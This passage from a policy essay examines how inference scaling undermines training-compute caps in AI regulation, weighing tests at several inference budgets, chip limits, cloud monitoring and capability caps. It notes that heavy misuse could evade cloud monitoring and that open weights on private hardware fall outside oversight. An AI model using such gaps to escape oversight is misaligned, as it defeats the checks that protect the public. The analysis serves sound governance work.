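The simplest remedy is to set the cap lower than seems necessary. If a dangerous ability first appears in models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a cap of 10²⁴ leaves a margin for methods applied after training that are equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. MIRI set its cap partly to leave such a margin, but for better training algorithms. If those algorithms keep cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year, they alone will use up a tenfold margin in about two years.

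A margin large enough to allow for gains of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, the most that Villalobos and Atkinson expected from a combination of techniques, would put the cap in this example between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission describes 10²³ FLOP as typical for a model with only one billion parameters, so such a cap would prohibit almost every useful language model.

Ord considers using two thresholds, for example 10²⁶ FLOP for ordinary models and 10²⁴ for models that have had extra training to make good use of heavy inference, but worries that this would complicate the rules. A bigger problem is that the extra training can take very little data and compute, as it did for s1 (*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, 2025). Almost any model between the two thresholds could therefore be turned into a reasoning model within hours, so a cautious regulator would have to apply the lower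 threshold to all of them.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests including inference in any compute measure meant to reflect performance. Ord objects that the law would then regulate how people use a model instead of the model itself. For example, the same weights could become illegal to use if the answer was too long.

### Tests at several inference budgets

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest inference budget they offer, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep reasoning logs for high-risk uses. None of this needs a research breakthrough. But a declared maximum holds only if the developer runs the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can choose a larger budget. Caparelli Piochi concedes that for open models the declaration could only be part of the published documentation.

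Goemans and colleagues propose asking what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. This suits open-weight models better, because the tester can choose a budget to match that of a criminal group or a government. Such testing is also affordable. At the Kimi K2.6 price, testing a model on 100 tasks with 3,000 to 16,000 times the usual inference would cost $12,000 to $64,000. Using a million times the usual inference would cost $4 million, still far less than a frontier training run.

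Testers can't try harnesses that don't exist yet, so Goemans and colleagues also recommend retesting models after release and watching public benchmarks for new techniques. If later tests of a hosted model give worrying results, the developer can restrict access. With open weights, the authorities can only use later results to learn what they need to defend against, so the high-budget tests need to come before release.

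### Limits on chips

The MIRI draft already contains powers that would reduce the supply of inference. It would put large clusters under inspection, allow caps on the number of AI chips made each year, and let inspectors restrict how fast chips run. The drafters included these powers mainly to prevent secret training and sudden breakouts from the agreement.

Limits on chips would affect mass use far more than single tasks, because even 16 H100s can produce a few heavily boosted answers. An excluded developer would be unable to sell frontier-level answers to the public, but a small group could still produce the few it needed. A regulator concerned about weapons or hacking would fear that small group most.

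Cloud companies could watch for suspicious use instead. Goemans and colleagues discuss checks on customers' identities, automatic scans for dangerous content, and alerts when someone uses an unusual amount of inference. They doubt that heavy misuse would stand out. An answer with 3,000 times the usual inference takes 30 million tokens, which a hundred ordinary agents, each writing 35 tokens per second, produce in under two and a half hours. Goemans and colleagues think the signals would work better together, but privacy law could prevent companies from combining them.

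Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings are also based on commercial providers. Ansari treats open models on private hardware as a gap in coverage, and an excluded developer with downloaded weights falls into it.

### Caps on capability

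A limit on capability would apply whether an ability came from training, inference or a harness. Ord suggests that regulators rely more on tests of what models can do when given large inference budgets. He says California's AI safety law wouldn't allow this because its threshold is based on compute. The AI Act would, since it lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute.

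Nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, so MIRI's draft uses training compute to decide in advance which runs are illegal or need approval. Inspectors can then stop an approved run if the model starts to show worrying abilities. This would catch a model that is dangerous when they test it, but not one that becomes dangerous two years later because someone wrote a better harness.

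Regulators also need a fixed level at which to enforce a capability cap. But if governments want to keep excluded developers a certain distance behind a licensed project, the permitted level would have to rise whenever the project improved, and regulators would need to know how capable the project's unreleased models were.
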